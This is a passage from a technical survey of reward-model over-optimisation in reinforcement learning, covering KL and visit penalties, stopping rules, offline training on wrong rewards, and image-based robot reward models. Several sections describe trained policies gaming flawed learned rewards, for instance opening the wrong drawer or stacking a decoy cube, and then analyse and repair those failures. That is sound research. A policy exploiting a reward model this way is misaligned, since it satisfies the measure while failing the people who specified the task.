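The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop after a fixed number of steps. An experimenter can also penalise the policy for moving away from a known one, end the run when further gains in learned return look unsafe, or train only on recorded behaviour. None of these methods corrects the reward model. They are meant to keep the policy away from the model's errors, but they can just as easily keep it away from better behaviour, so the experimenter has to weigh the protection against the loss of true return.

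### What counts as more optimisation

Several training settings affect how hard a policy is optimised, and they have no common scale. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the effective range of policies an agent can search. On HalfCheetah, a longer training run, a larger policy network, a better learning algorithm and a weaker penalty would all widen that range, as would finer control of the torques and more accurate observations.

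"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (2022) reports the best-known experiments on policy size, although they used hand-written proxies and no MuJoCo tasks. The number of network weights varied by two to four orders of magnitude, and the true reward fell as the networks grew in five of nine cases. In a traffic simulation, the true reward penalised long commutes while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway. Larger ones kept it waiting on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down.

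A larger policy does not always over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but both models had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both models were competent before optimisation against the reward model began, which may be why size mattered less than it did for the traffic agents.

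KL divergence from the starting policy is a poor way to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike. On a MuJoCo task, the return under one frozen learned reward model is therefore probably a better horizontal axis than KL divergence.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

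The effect of a KL penalty is easiest to work out for an agent that chooses between complete behaviours $b$. Let $\hat R(b)$ be the learned return of a behaviour and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$ its probability under the starting policy. The agent maximises

$$\sum_b\pi(b)\hat R(b)-\beta\sum_b\pi(b)\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The closed form given earlier multiplies each starting probability by the exponentiated reward. With $Z$ chosen so that the results add up to 1, it is

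$$\pi_\beta(b)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{\hat R(b)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{\hat R(b)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat R(b)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\beta(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum. In a deterministic simulator, the result also holds for whole episodes from a given starting state, because the expected divergences of the individual action choices sum to the divergence between the two episode distributions.

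Suppose a HalfCheetah can run slowly, run fast or slide on its back. Slow running earns 4,000 points per episode under both rewards and fast running earns 10,000 under both. Sliding truly earns 1,000, but the reward model gives it 11,000. With $\beta=1{,}000$, the weights are $0.9e^4\approx49$ for slow running, $0.09e^{10}\approx1{,}982$ for fast running and $0.01e^{11}\approx599$ for sliding. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row of this table:

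| Policy | Slow running | Fast running | Sliding | Learned return | True return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 4,610 | 4,510 | 0 |
| $\beta=1{,}000$ | 2% | 75% | 23% | 10,100 | 7,800 | 2.2 |
| $\beta=250$ | 0% | 14% | 86% | 10,900 | 2,300 | 3.9 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 11,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 |

Weakening the penalty from 1,000 to 250 raises the learned return by 8% but cuts the true return by 70%. Sliding has a false advantage of 1,000 points over fast running. This advantage multiplies the odds of sliding by $e\approx2.7$ when the penalty is 1,000, and by $e^4\approx55$ when it is 250.

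An experimenter could not tell from the learned returns alone which value of $\beta$ was better. The right value also depends on the scale of the learned reward, so it would need adjusting for a different reward model.

### Starting from random weights

The formula multiplies the starting policy's probabilities, so it cannot create a behaviour that the policy never produces, and it can make an extremely rare behaviour likely only if the penalty is very weak. This is a serious limit for locomotion, where the starting policy usually has random weights and cannot run.

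Suppose an untrained HalfCheetah nearly always flails, for a return of 0, and runs fast for a whole episode, for a return of 10,000, with probability $10^{-100}$. Running becomes as likely as flailing only when $e^{10{,}000/\beta}$ reaches $10^{100}$, which requires $\beta\approx43$. At that value, the false advantage of 1,000 points multiplies the odds of sliding over running by about ten billion. The penalty would therefore prevent sliding only if the untrained robot were more than ten billion times as likely to run as to slide, and sliding is surely easier. A penalty weak enough to let the robot learn to run is thus too weak to stop the exploit.

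The related limits in some standard algorithms do not solve this problem. SAC's bonus for varied actions is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniformly random ones, so it does not keep the robot near the reward model's data. TRPO and PPO limit only the size of each update, so the policy can still move any distance from the initial policy over many updates. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's limit appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty towards the initial policy, but they do not know why.

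A KL penalty may not help even when the starting policy is competent. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, they found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their setting, the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

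### Penalising changes in visits

Two policies can choose similar actions yet visit very different states. Suppose a base policy has a 0.001% chance per step of flipping a HalfCheetah onto its back, where it stays. The robot then spends about 0.5% of its time on its back. A new policy raises the chance to 1% per step and otherwise acts identically. It flips the robot after about 100 steps on average, so the robot spends about 90% of the episode on its back. The time spent upside down rises 180-fold, although the KL divergence between the policies' action choices averages only about 0.006 per step over the episode.

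Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar example with a simulated diabetes patient. Their proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions look much like the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalise changes in visits instead. Rearranging their bound on the gain in true reward, given earlier, yields an objective to maximise:

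$$\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{base}})},\qquad\lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\hat J$ is the average learned reward per step. As before, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ the learned reward's standard deviation, both under the base policy. A correlation of 0.9 calls for a penalty weight of about 0.44 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.5 for about 0.87. The penalty has no simple formula in terms of the policy network, so the training loop estimates it:

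1. Run the current policy and the base policy.
2. Train a discriminator to tell their states and actions apart. Its log-odds estimate $\ln(d_\pi/d_{\text{base}})$.
3. Subtract a multiple of the estimated visit ratio $d_\pi/d_{\text{base}}$ from the learned reward at each step.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted reward, and return to step 1.

A KL version would penalise the logarithm of the ratio instead. If the new policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the logarithm is only 6.9, so the $\chi^2$ version discourages unfamiliar states much more strongly.

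The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, the tomato-watering grid world and a language model. None was a MuJoCo task. These are the median true returns over five seeds for the four control settings, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on state-action visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
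| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst failures. On insulin dosing, the action penalty did not improve on the base policy, while the visit penalty closed 86% of the gap to training on the true reward. On the pandemic task, the visit penalty closed only 11%. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for the language model because it makes a single decision per prompt.

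The table somewhat overstates how well all the penalties work, because it reports each one at the weight, of several tried, that gave the highest true return. Someone without access to the true reward could not choose the weight this way. The theoretical value of $\lambda$ does not fully solve this problem, since it depends on a correlation with the hidden reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that visit penalties worked well over a wider range of weights than action penalties, which makes a bad choice of weight less likely.

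Tien and colleagues tested a similar penalty. They froze a discriminator of the kind they used to measure KL divergence and subtracted a multiple of its estimate from the learned reward. They compared weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 with no penalty. The penalty did not help at any weight, and it made both performance and reward misidentification worse.

Their explanation is that the discriminator gave the agent something else to exploit. A frozen discriminator has learned to recognise only the earlier policy's behaviour. For example, it might recognise a Reacher arm that spins at the usual speed but misclassify one that shakes. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining their discriminator, so it could learn to recognise new exploits.

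That may be the decisive difference, but the two studies also differ in what the policy had to stay close to. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, the reward model's training data ranged from expert behaviour to random actions, so a policy could resemble the data without performing well. The base policies in the other study were at least reasonable attempts at the task. An experiment on Reacher comparing a frozen discriminator with a continually updated one would help settle the question.

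### Stopping before the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that does not need a base policy. It follows from their geometric account, in which the true return can start falling when the policy reaches a limit and has to change direction. The rule needs an estimate of how much the proxy and true rewards could differ.

Treat a reward as an arrow in the space of state-action visits, after removing the parts that no policy can affect. The angle between two such arrows is zero if the rewards rank all policies identically. Suppose the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the learned one, and the latest update moved the visits in a direction at an angle $\phi$ to the learned reward. In the worst case the true reward tilts the other way, at an angle of $\phi+\theta$ to the movement. The true return could then be falling if $\phi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which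 is the same as $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. In terms of measurable quantities, training should stop when

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert\hat r\rVert$$

where $\eta_i$ lists how often policy $i$ visits each state and action, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward after the same removal. The left side is the learned return gained per unit of change in behaviour.

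In the earlier HalfCheetah example, the learned reward was speed plus leg activity, and the true reward was speed minus half the leg activity. With speed and leg activity as the two directions, the angle between the rewards is about 72 degrees, and training stops when the learned reward's gain per unit of movement falls below 1.34. While speed and leg activity rise together, the gain is 1.41, so training continues. Once the robot reaches top speed and only leg activity can rise, the gain drops to 1 and training stops, just before the true reward would have started to fall.

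If the experimenter had assumed an angle of at most 40 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.91 and training would have continued into the decline. The rule can also stop training too early. If the true reward had been speed *plus* half the leg activity, the rule with the 72-degree bound would still have stopped at top speed, although further training would have increased the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on the same gridworlds, trees and random environments in which the true return had peaked and fallen in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy and true rewards were close. High losses are not surprising, because in the other four-fifths of cases the true return did not fall, so stopping early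 could only reduce it.

The rule would be difficult to use on a MuJoCo task. Estimating visits from sampled episodes is noisy even in small environments, and HalfCheetah has 23 continuous dimensions. The angle also has to be estimated, because it depends on the hidden reward, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low.

The rule is also optimal only if the gain per unit of movement keeps shrinking during training. A HalfCheetah that starts from random weights may flail for a long time before it finds a gait that earns much reward. The rule would still avoid a fall in true reward, but it might end the run before the robot learned to move.

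Karwowski and colleagues suggest that the rule might be more useful for deciding when to collect more comparisons, because the condition shows when the remaining uncertainty about the reward starts to matter.

### Training on a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning limits the policy to what it can learn from recorded data. An experimenter fits a reward model to comparisons, uses it to label every transition in a dataset, and trains a policy on those transitions without running the simulator. The policy therefore cannot try an exploit and be rewarded for it. Training could still overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, so offline algorithms add some form of pessimism about them.

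Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm in most of the recent preference studies, learns values only for recorded actions. It then trains the policy to copy those actions, weighting each by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ measures how much better the action is than is typical in that state. The KL-regularised optimum has the same weights if the recorded behaviour is taken as the starting policy. If the dataset includes competent running, offline training therefore avoids the problem of starting from a randomly initialised policy.

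D4RL is a widely used collection of such datasets. For each robot, "medium-replay" contains the experience of an agent trained to a moderate level, and "medium-expert" mixes the behaviour of a moderate policy with that of an expert. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) used IQL to train policies on the true reward and on two rewards learned from between 100 and 500 human-labelled pairs per dataset. One came from Preference Transformer, which fits a sequence model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other came from their own method, SARA, which summarises all the preferred segments as one vector and rewards behaviour by its similarity to that vector.

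The table shows the average score over eight seeds and its standard deviation, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The number in brackets is the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the dataset's transitions.

| Dataset | True reward | Preference Transformer | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 92.3 ± 13.6 | 74.5 ± 21.3 (0.04) | 84.7 ± 3.1 (0.39) |
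| Hopper, medium-expert | 80.8 ± 44.5 | 89.6 ± 28.3 (−0.09) | 80.5 ± 48.1 (0.55) |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 77.5 ± 15.5 | 74.4 ± 8.0 (0.34) | 78.2 ± 5.8 (0.73) |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.6 ± 8.5 | 109.7 ± 1.1 (0.50) | 108.4 ± 5.4 (0.84) |

Learned rewards average higher than the true reward in several rows, but this is weak evidence that they are better. The largest lead is 9 points, for Preference Transformer on the Hopper medium-expert data. If the true reward's standard deviation of 44.5 there describes the spread between seeds, its average alone has a standard error of about 16 points.

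Yuan and colleagues similarly claim that both of their transformer reward models beat IQL with the true reward on Walker2d medium-expert. The two models scored 107.2 and 108.4, but the paper's results table does not include the true-reward score. Rajaram and colleagues measured a true-reward baseline of 107.6, which lies between the two. With differences this small, the ranking could depend on whose baseline is used.

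More surprisingly, a policy trained on the Preference Transformer reward for the Hopper medium-expert data scored nearly 90, even though that reward is slightly negatively correlated with the true reward. When Rajaram and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels for Walker2d medium-expert, the correlation fell to −0.14, but the policy still scored 93.7.

They suggest that a reward fitted to good labels on expert-heavy data can be more useful for training than the true reward. That could explain the Hopper result, but could hardly explain the one with 40% of the labels flipped. Potential shaping may be part of the explanation, because it can lower the correlation between learned and true rewards on individual transitions without changing the best policy. Much of the policy's performance also probably came from the dataset.

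### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li's results with meaningless rewards, mentioned earlier, show how much a dataset alone can contribute to a policy's performance. Li mainly used ATAC, a pessimistic offline method. On Hopper, policies trained on zero, random or negated rewards often did significantly better than both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. Some also did better than the policy trained on the true reward.

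Hopping robots trained with the negated reward stayed up longer than those that imitated the data. This is surprising because the negated reward is negative at almost every step, so the best response is to fall over immediately and end the episode. Similar effects appeared with four other offline algorithms, including IQL, and on dozens of datasets.

Li calls the cause a survival instinct. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

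$$\max_\pi\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\{D(s,a)=0\}\big]\le0$$

The constraint forbids the policy from ever visiting a state-action pair absent from the data distribution $D$. It applies to all future steps, so an action that appears in the data is still unacceptable if it leads to a state with no recorded actions.

On Hopper, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so bad episodes are shorter than good ones. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about whatever follows the end of a recording, which makes long episodes look best under almost any reward. A policy that stays within the data therefore stays upright, and in these datasets an upright robot is usually hopping forward.

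Li proves that a pessimistic algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data are "positively biased". Data are positively biased if every policy that does well on the wrong reward while staying within the data also does well on the true one. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so differences in episode length cannot create this bias. The data could still be biased in another way, for instance if they contained only good running.

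If the dataset contains mostly bad behaviour, pessimism can keep the policy close to that behaviour even when the reward is correct.

These results make D4RL scores hard to interpret as evidence about reward models. Li recommends training every offline algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how much of the score comes from the data. Neither of the two preference studies includes this test among its baselines. Without it, a score of 90 on Hopper does not show that the reward model would be safe to optimise online, where the robot can reach states outside the dataset.

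More varied comparisons help to correct the reward model's errors, but a more varied policy dataset gives an offline agent more room to exploit the errors that remain, although it also raises the best true return the agent could reach with a correct reward. The comparisons and the policy data can come from different recordings, so an experimenter could fit the reward model to a wide range of good and bad behaviour and then train the policy only on the better episodes. None of these studies tested that combination.

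## Image-based reward models in robot manipulation

Most of the reward models described so far received numbers from a simulator, such as joint velocities or a spoon's distance from a mouth. A real robot usually has only camera images and a goal given as a sentence, such as "open the middle drawer". Researchers increasingly use reward models that score images for these tasks. Training a policy on these models can produce ordinary over-optimisation. It can also make the policy better at its task while making it more likely to act on the wrong object.

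### From success classifiers to vision-language models

The older kind of image-based reward is a success classifier. An experimenter collects images of finished and unfinished attempts and trains a network to tell them apart. The agent's reward is the network's estimated probability of success. Each task needs its own classifier. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) that a classifier can reject only the kinds of failure shown in its training images.

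A vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images and text from the internet, can avoid this task-by-task training. It converts the camera frames and the text instruction into vectors and processes them together, so its output depends on both. The simplest way to get a reward is to ask the model whether the video shows the instruction carried out, and to count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) traces this approach to success detectors from 2023. Later models also estimate how far the task has progressed.

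In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on such yes-or-no answers in a task where a simulated arm picks up a nut and puts it in place. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Across five seeds, the policy clearly over-optimised the learned reward, which rose during training even though the policy never completed the task.

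Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy was to reword the vision-language model's instruction. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and the program kept a wording if it scored higher on clips from a few demonstrations. The score was the share of unfinished clips that the first model rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepted. The search can get stuck on a wording that makes the model always answer "no", because that wording scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so they restarted the search several times. The method improved policy learning across their tasks. But all the clips came from successful demonstrations, so they could not be used to test whether the model also accepts the right action on the wrong object.

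### Robometer and RoboReward

Two models from 2026 were made by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, on large collections of robot videos. These collections contain mostly successes, so the training of both models has to account for the shortage of failures.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each finished episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They turned successes into failures either by keeping the video and changing the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, or by cutting the video short. This gave about 45,000 training examples. On 2,831 test episodes that people had checked, the 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models.

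*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) scores every frame. It inserts a marker after each frame, and small output networks use the model's internal state at that marker to predict progress and the probability of success. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the training target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. The target for success is 1 at the last frame and 0 at all earlier frames.

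Failed attempts have no obvious progress values, so the reward model's third output predicts which of two videos follows the instruction better. The training pairs match a success with a failure, a video with a partly reversed copy of itself, or a video of the instructed task with one of a different task. In the last case, the video of the different task has a target progress of zero. The training data contain over a million robot and human videos.

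RoboReward and Robometer both improved policies on physical robots. RoboReward's scores raised the success rate from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer, while rewards from a person raised it to 75% and 90%. In a separate experiment, Robometer raised success on a pick-and-place task from 20% to 85%, while the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. Liang and colleagues attributed the gap between the two models to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Later tests showed the same weakness in Robometer.

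### The drawer experiment

The October 2026 preprint *CriticHack* tests these reward models by training policies on them and measuring the outcomes independently. In its main task, a robot arm in a MuJoCo simulation has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The simulator's record of drawer positions puts every attempt into one of three groups:

- In a success, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
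- In a wrong-object failure, the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- All remaining attempts are other failures. Most of them achieve very little.

The robot uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce a short sequence of actions. The policy first learned from demonstrations. PPO then adjusted all 252 million weights of the noise-removing network over 5,040 episodes. The only reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames. Control runs instead used the true reward, the middle drawer's final opening as a fraction of 54 mm. The researchers tested every policy on the same 512 evaluation seeds, each fixing the random numbers for one episode.

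The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of these episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed both rates, in percentage points:

| Reward used for training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8 billion weights) | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
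| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Only the reward differs between the rows, so it must be the cause. Three more runs each with Robometer and true completion gave the same result. Wrong-object failures increased more in all eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight control runs.

The published recipe in the third row rewards progress at every step and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, the reward model's prediction was more likely to cross that threshold when the robot had opened the wrong drawer (89% of episodes) than when it had succeeded (73%).

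The effect was weaker when training started from a different policy, which had already been trained on both reward models. From that policy, training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training on a version of the true reward raised success by 13.3 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.6 points.

This pattern differs from a fall in true return, since success rose under Robometer training and, over eight runs each, ended only 4.5 points below the controls. The true reward barely measures the damage, because a robot that opens the upper drawer gets the same completion score as one that never moves. The problem shows up only in a separate count of wrong-object failures.

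### Why the usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks that practitioners usually run on a reward model. It gave successes higher scores than failures before it was used for training, and the success rate went up afterwards.

The check before training usually uses the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failures score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 1 when every success scores higher than every failure, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

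Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's episodes was 0.850. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, however, it was only 0.539, little better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{wrong-object failures}}{\text{all failures}}$$

Here $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares successes with wrong-object failures, and $A_{\text{other}}$ compares them with other failures. The 512 episodes included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda=72/424\approx0.17$. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is

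$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.85$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The second starting policy produced a similar result. Over nearly 21,000 episodes from that policy and its trained versions, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was only 0.372, meaning that Robometer usually scored the failures higher. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

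Medical-imaging researchers use the term hidden stratification for this problem, in which good average accuracy hides poor accuracy on an important subgroup. Training can then make the subgroup much more common, as with sliding, which the HalfCheetah did in 0.1% of the data.

Rescoring the same videos under different instructions showed that Robometer's scores reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction specified. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to almost zero. But when it was to open the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average than those in which it had opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60).

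Checking the success rate cannot reveal this either, because successes and wrong-object failures both increased. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) likewise warns that better policy performance does not prove that a reward is faithful.

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the success of policies trained on it in three simulated tasks. The drawer results are compatible with this finding, but they show that a reward model can be accurate enough to raise the success rate and still encourage a particular kind of failure, which a correlation with success would not reveal.

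### Which outcomes grow

*CriticHack* explains the result with the KL-regularised optimum described earlier, which weights each episode by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its learned reward. When $\beta$ is large, so that optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}\approx1+r/\beta$. The share $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ then becomes roughly

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

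where $\bar r_c$ is the average reward of that outcome and $\bar r$ the average over all episodes. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average. It does not have to score higher than successes.

On the drawer task, the overall average was 0.32. With $\beta=1$ for illustration, the formula gives these shares (the score for other failures follows from the remaining figures):

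| Outcome | Share before | Mean Robometer score | Approximate share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 22.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 18.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 59.2% |

Wrong-object failures score slightly below successes, but they still become more common because both replace the many attempts that achieve little. This also happened in the training runs. On the same seeds, after Robometer training from the second starting policy, 302 other failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

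Under strong optimisation, the episodes with the highest scores determine the outcome. The researchers studied this in a smaller experiment that froze the noise-removing network and trained the policy only to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. One run showed over-optimisation in the usual sense, with Robometer's average score rising from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With the same flaw in the reward model, the true return can therefore keep rising or collapse, depending partly on how hard the policy is optimised and how much freedom it has.

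In the smaller experiment, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 combinations of task, reward model, training algorithm and decoy colour. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that measures how closely an image matches a description.

The starting policy's reward averages predicted the change in wrong-object failures better than its AUROC did. In the drawer settings with Robometer, that change had a correlation of 0.80 with a measure based on the formula and 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

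The formula only reweights behaviour that the starting policy already produces, so its predictions are rough when training changes the whole network. For one control reward, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 16 points. It predicts the direction of a change better than the size.

### A prediction made before training

A rule may fit results only because it was chosen after they were known, so *CriticHack* tested the rule on a second task, with the predictions fixed before training. In this task, a robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or nearly the same red.

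The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the correct cube half the time and the decoy the other half. It mostly chose a cube by its position and largely ignored its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the correct cube, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The researchers trained three policies for each arrangement:

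| Arrangement | Mean score, correct stacks | Mean score, decoy stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cube first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Correct cube second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Correct cube first, either decoy | 0.67 | about 0.45 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on the true reward eliminated decoy stacks, so their rise to 69% came from the learned reward. In the other two, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%.

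The last row is the most demanding test. Robometer scored stacks of the near-red decoy higher than stacks of the correct cube, but scored stacks of the blue decoy much lower. A policy that could choose separately for each decoy colour should have learned to stack the near-red one. This policy mostly chose the same position for both colours, and the combined scores were higher for the correct cube's position.

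The test also shows how much the rule depends on knowing which outcomes replace each other. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all episodes. Someone who compared them with that average, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase.

An experimenter can apply the rule before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, scoring the episodes with the reward model, and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. This check took 120 to 512 episodes in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine studies in which training changed the whole network, and for seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. But the check would miss any kind of failure that nobody thought to label in advance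 or that the starting policy never produces.

### Putting the other objects back

Stopping early would not have fixed the drawer policy. In training from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the run, 2.0 after half, 2.7 after three quarters and 3.8 at the end. Success also rose, so stopping early would have given up much of that gain without changing which behaviour was rewarded.

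Changing the instruction did not work either. The researchers subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". The resulting score ranked successes below wrong-object failures about four times out of five, because naming the top drawer had raised the scores of middle-drawer openings.

Their repair changes the images instead:

1. After an episode, restore the simulator state for each of the eight frames.
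2. Put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started. On the drawer task, these are the upper and lower drawers.
3. Render the frames again and score them with the same Robometer model.

A robot that opened the upper drawer now appears next to a drawer that has not moved, so it gets a low score. On the starting policy's drawer episodes, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

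Two control experiments help to explain why this works. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not fix the problem, and the decoy was still on the block in 47 to 91 of 128 episodes. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. Under this rule, successes on the drawer task fell to 25 out of 512, because the starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

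The repair needs a simulator that can restore and render each scene and a list of the objects that the instruction names, but no outcome labels. It could give misleading images in tasks where the robot has to move an object that the instruction doesn't name. Another option is to train a success classifier on outcomes recorded by the simulator. In six drawer runs, such a classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, it works for only one task and needs the outcome labels that a general reward model was supposed to make unnecessary.

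### Trials on a physical robot

The researchers then ran the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 arm and a real cabinet, without any further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each trained row combines three training runs:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
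| Trained on re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more common after Robometer training than after training on the true reward. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that these failures increased, but not by how much. The rise in success after Robometer training was within the margin of error. The policies trained on re-rendered frames ran after the others instead of alternating with them, which slightly weakens comparisons with them.

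These trials show that the behaviour learned in simulation carries over to hardware, but not what would happen if a policy trained on the physical robot. There is a warning sign for such training. When the researchers scored real videos of the starting policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

### How general the problem may be

*CriticHack* is a recent preprint, and no independent replication seems to exist yet. Its full training experiments cover two tasks, with RoboReward tested on only one of them. Both scenes contain a plausible wrong target, a drawer that is already partly open in one and a cube of a similar colour in the other. The results show that the failure can happen with widely used reward models, but not how often it happens in ordinary robot training.

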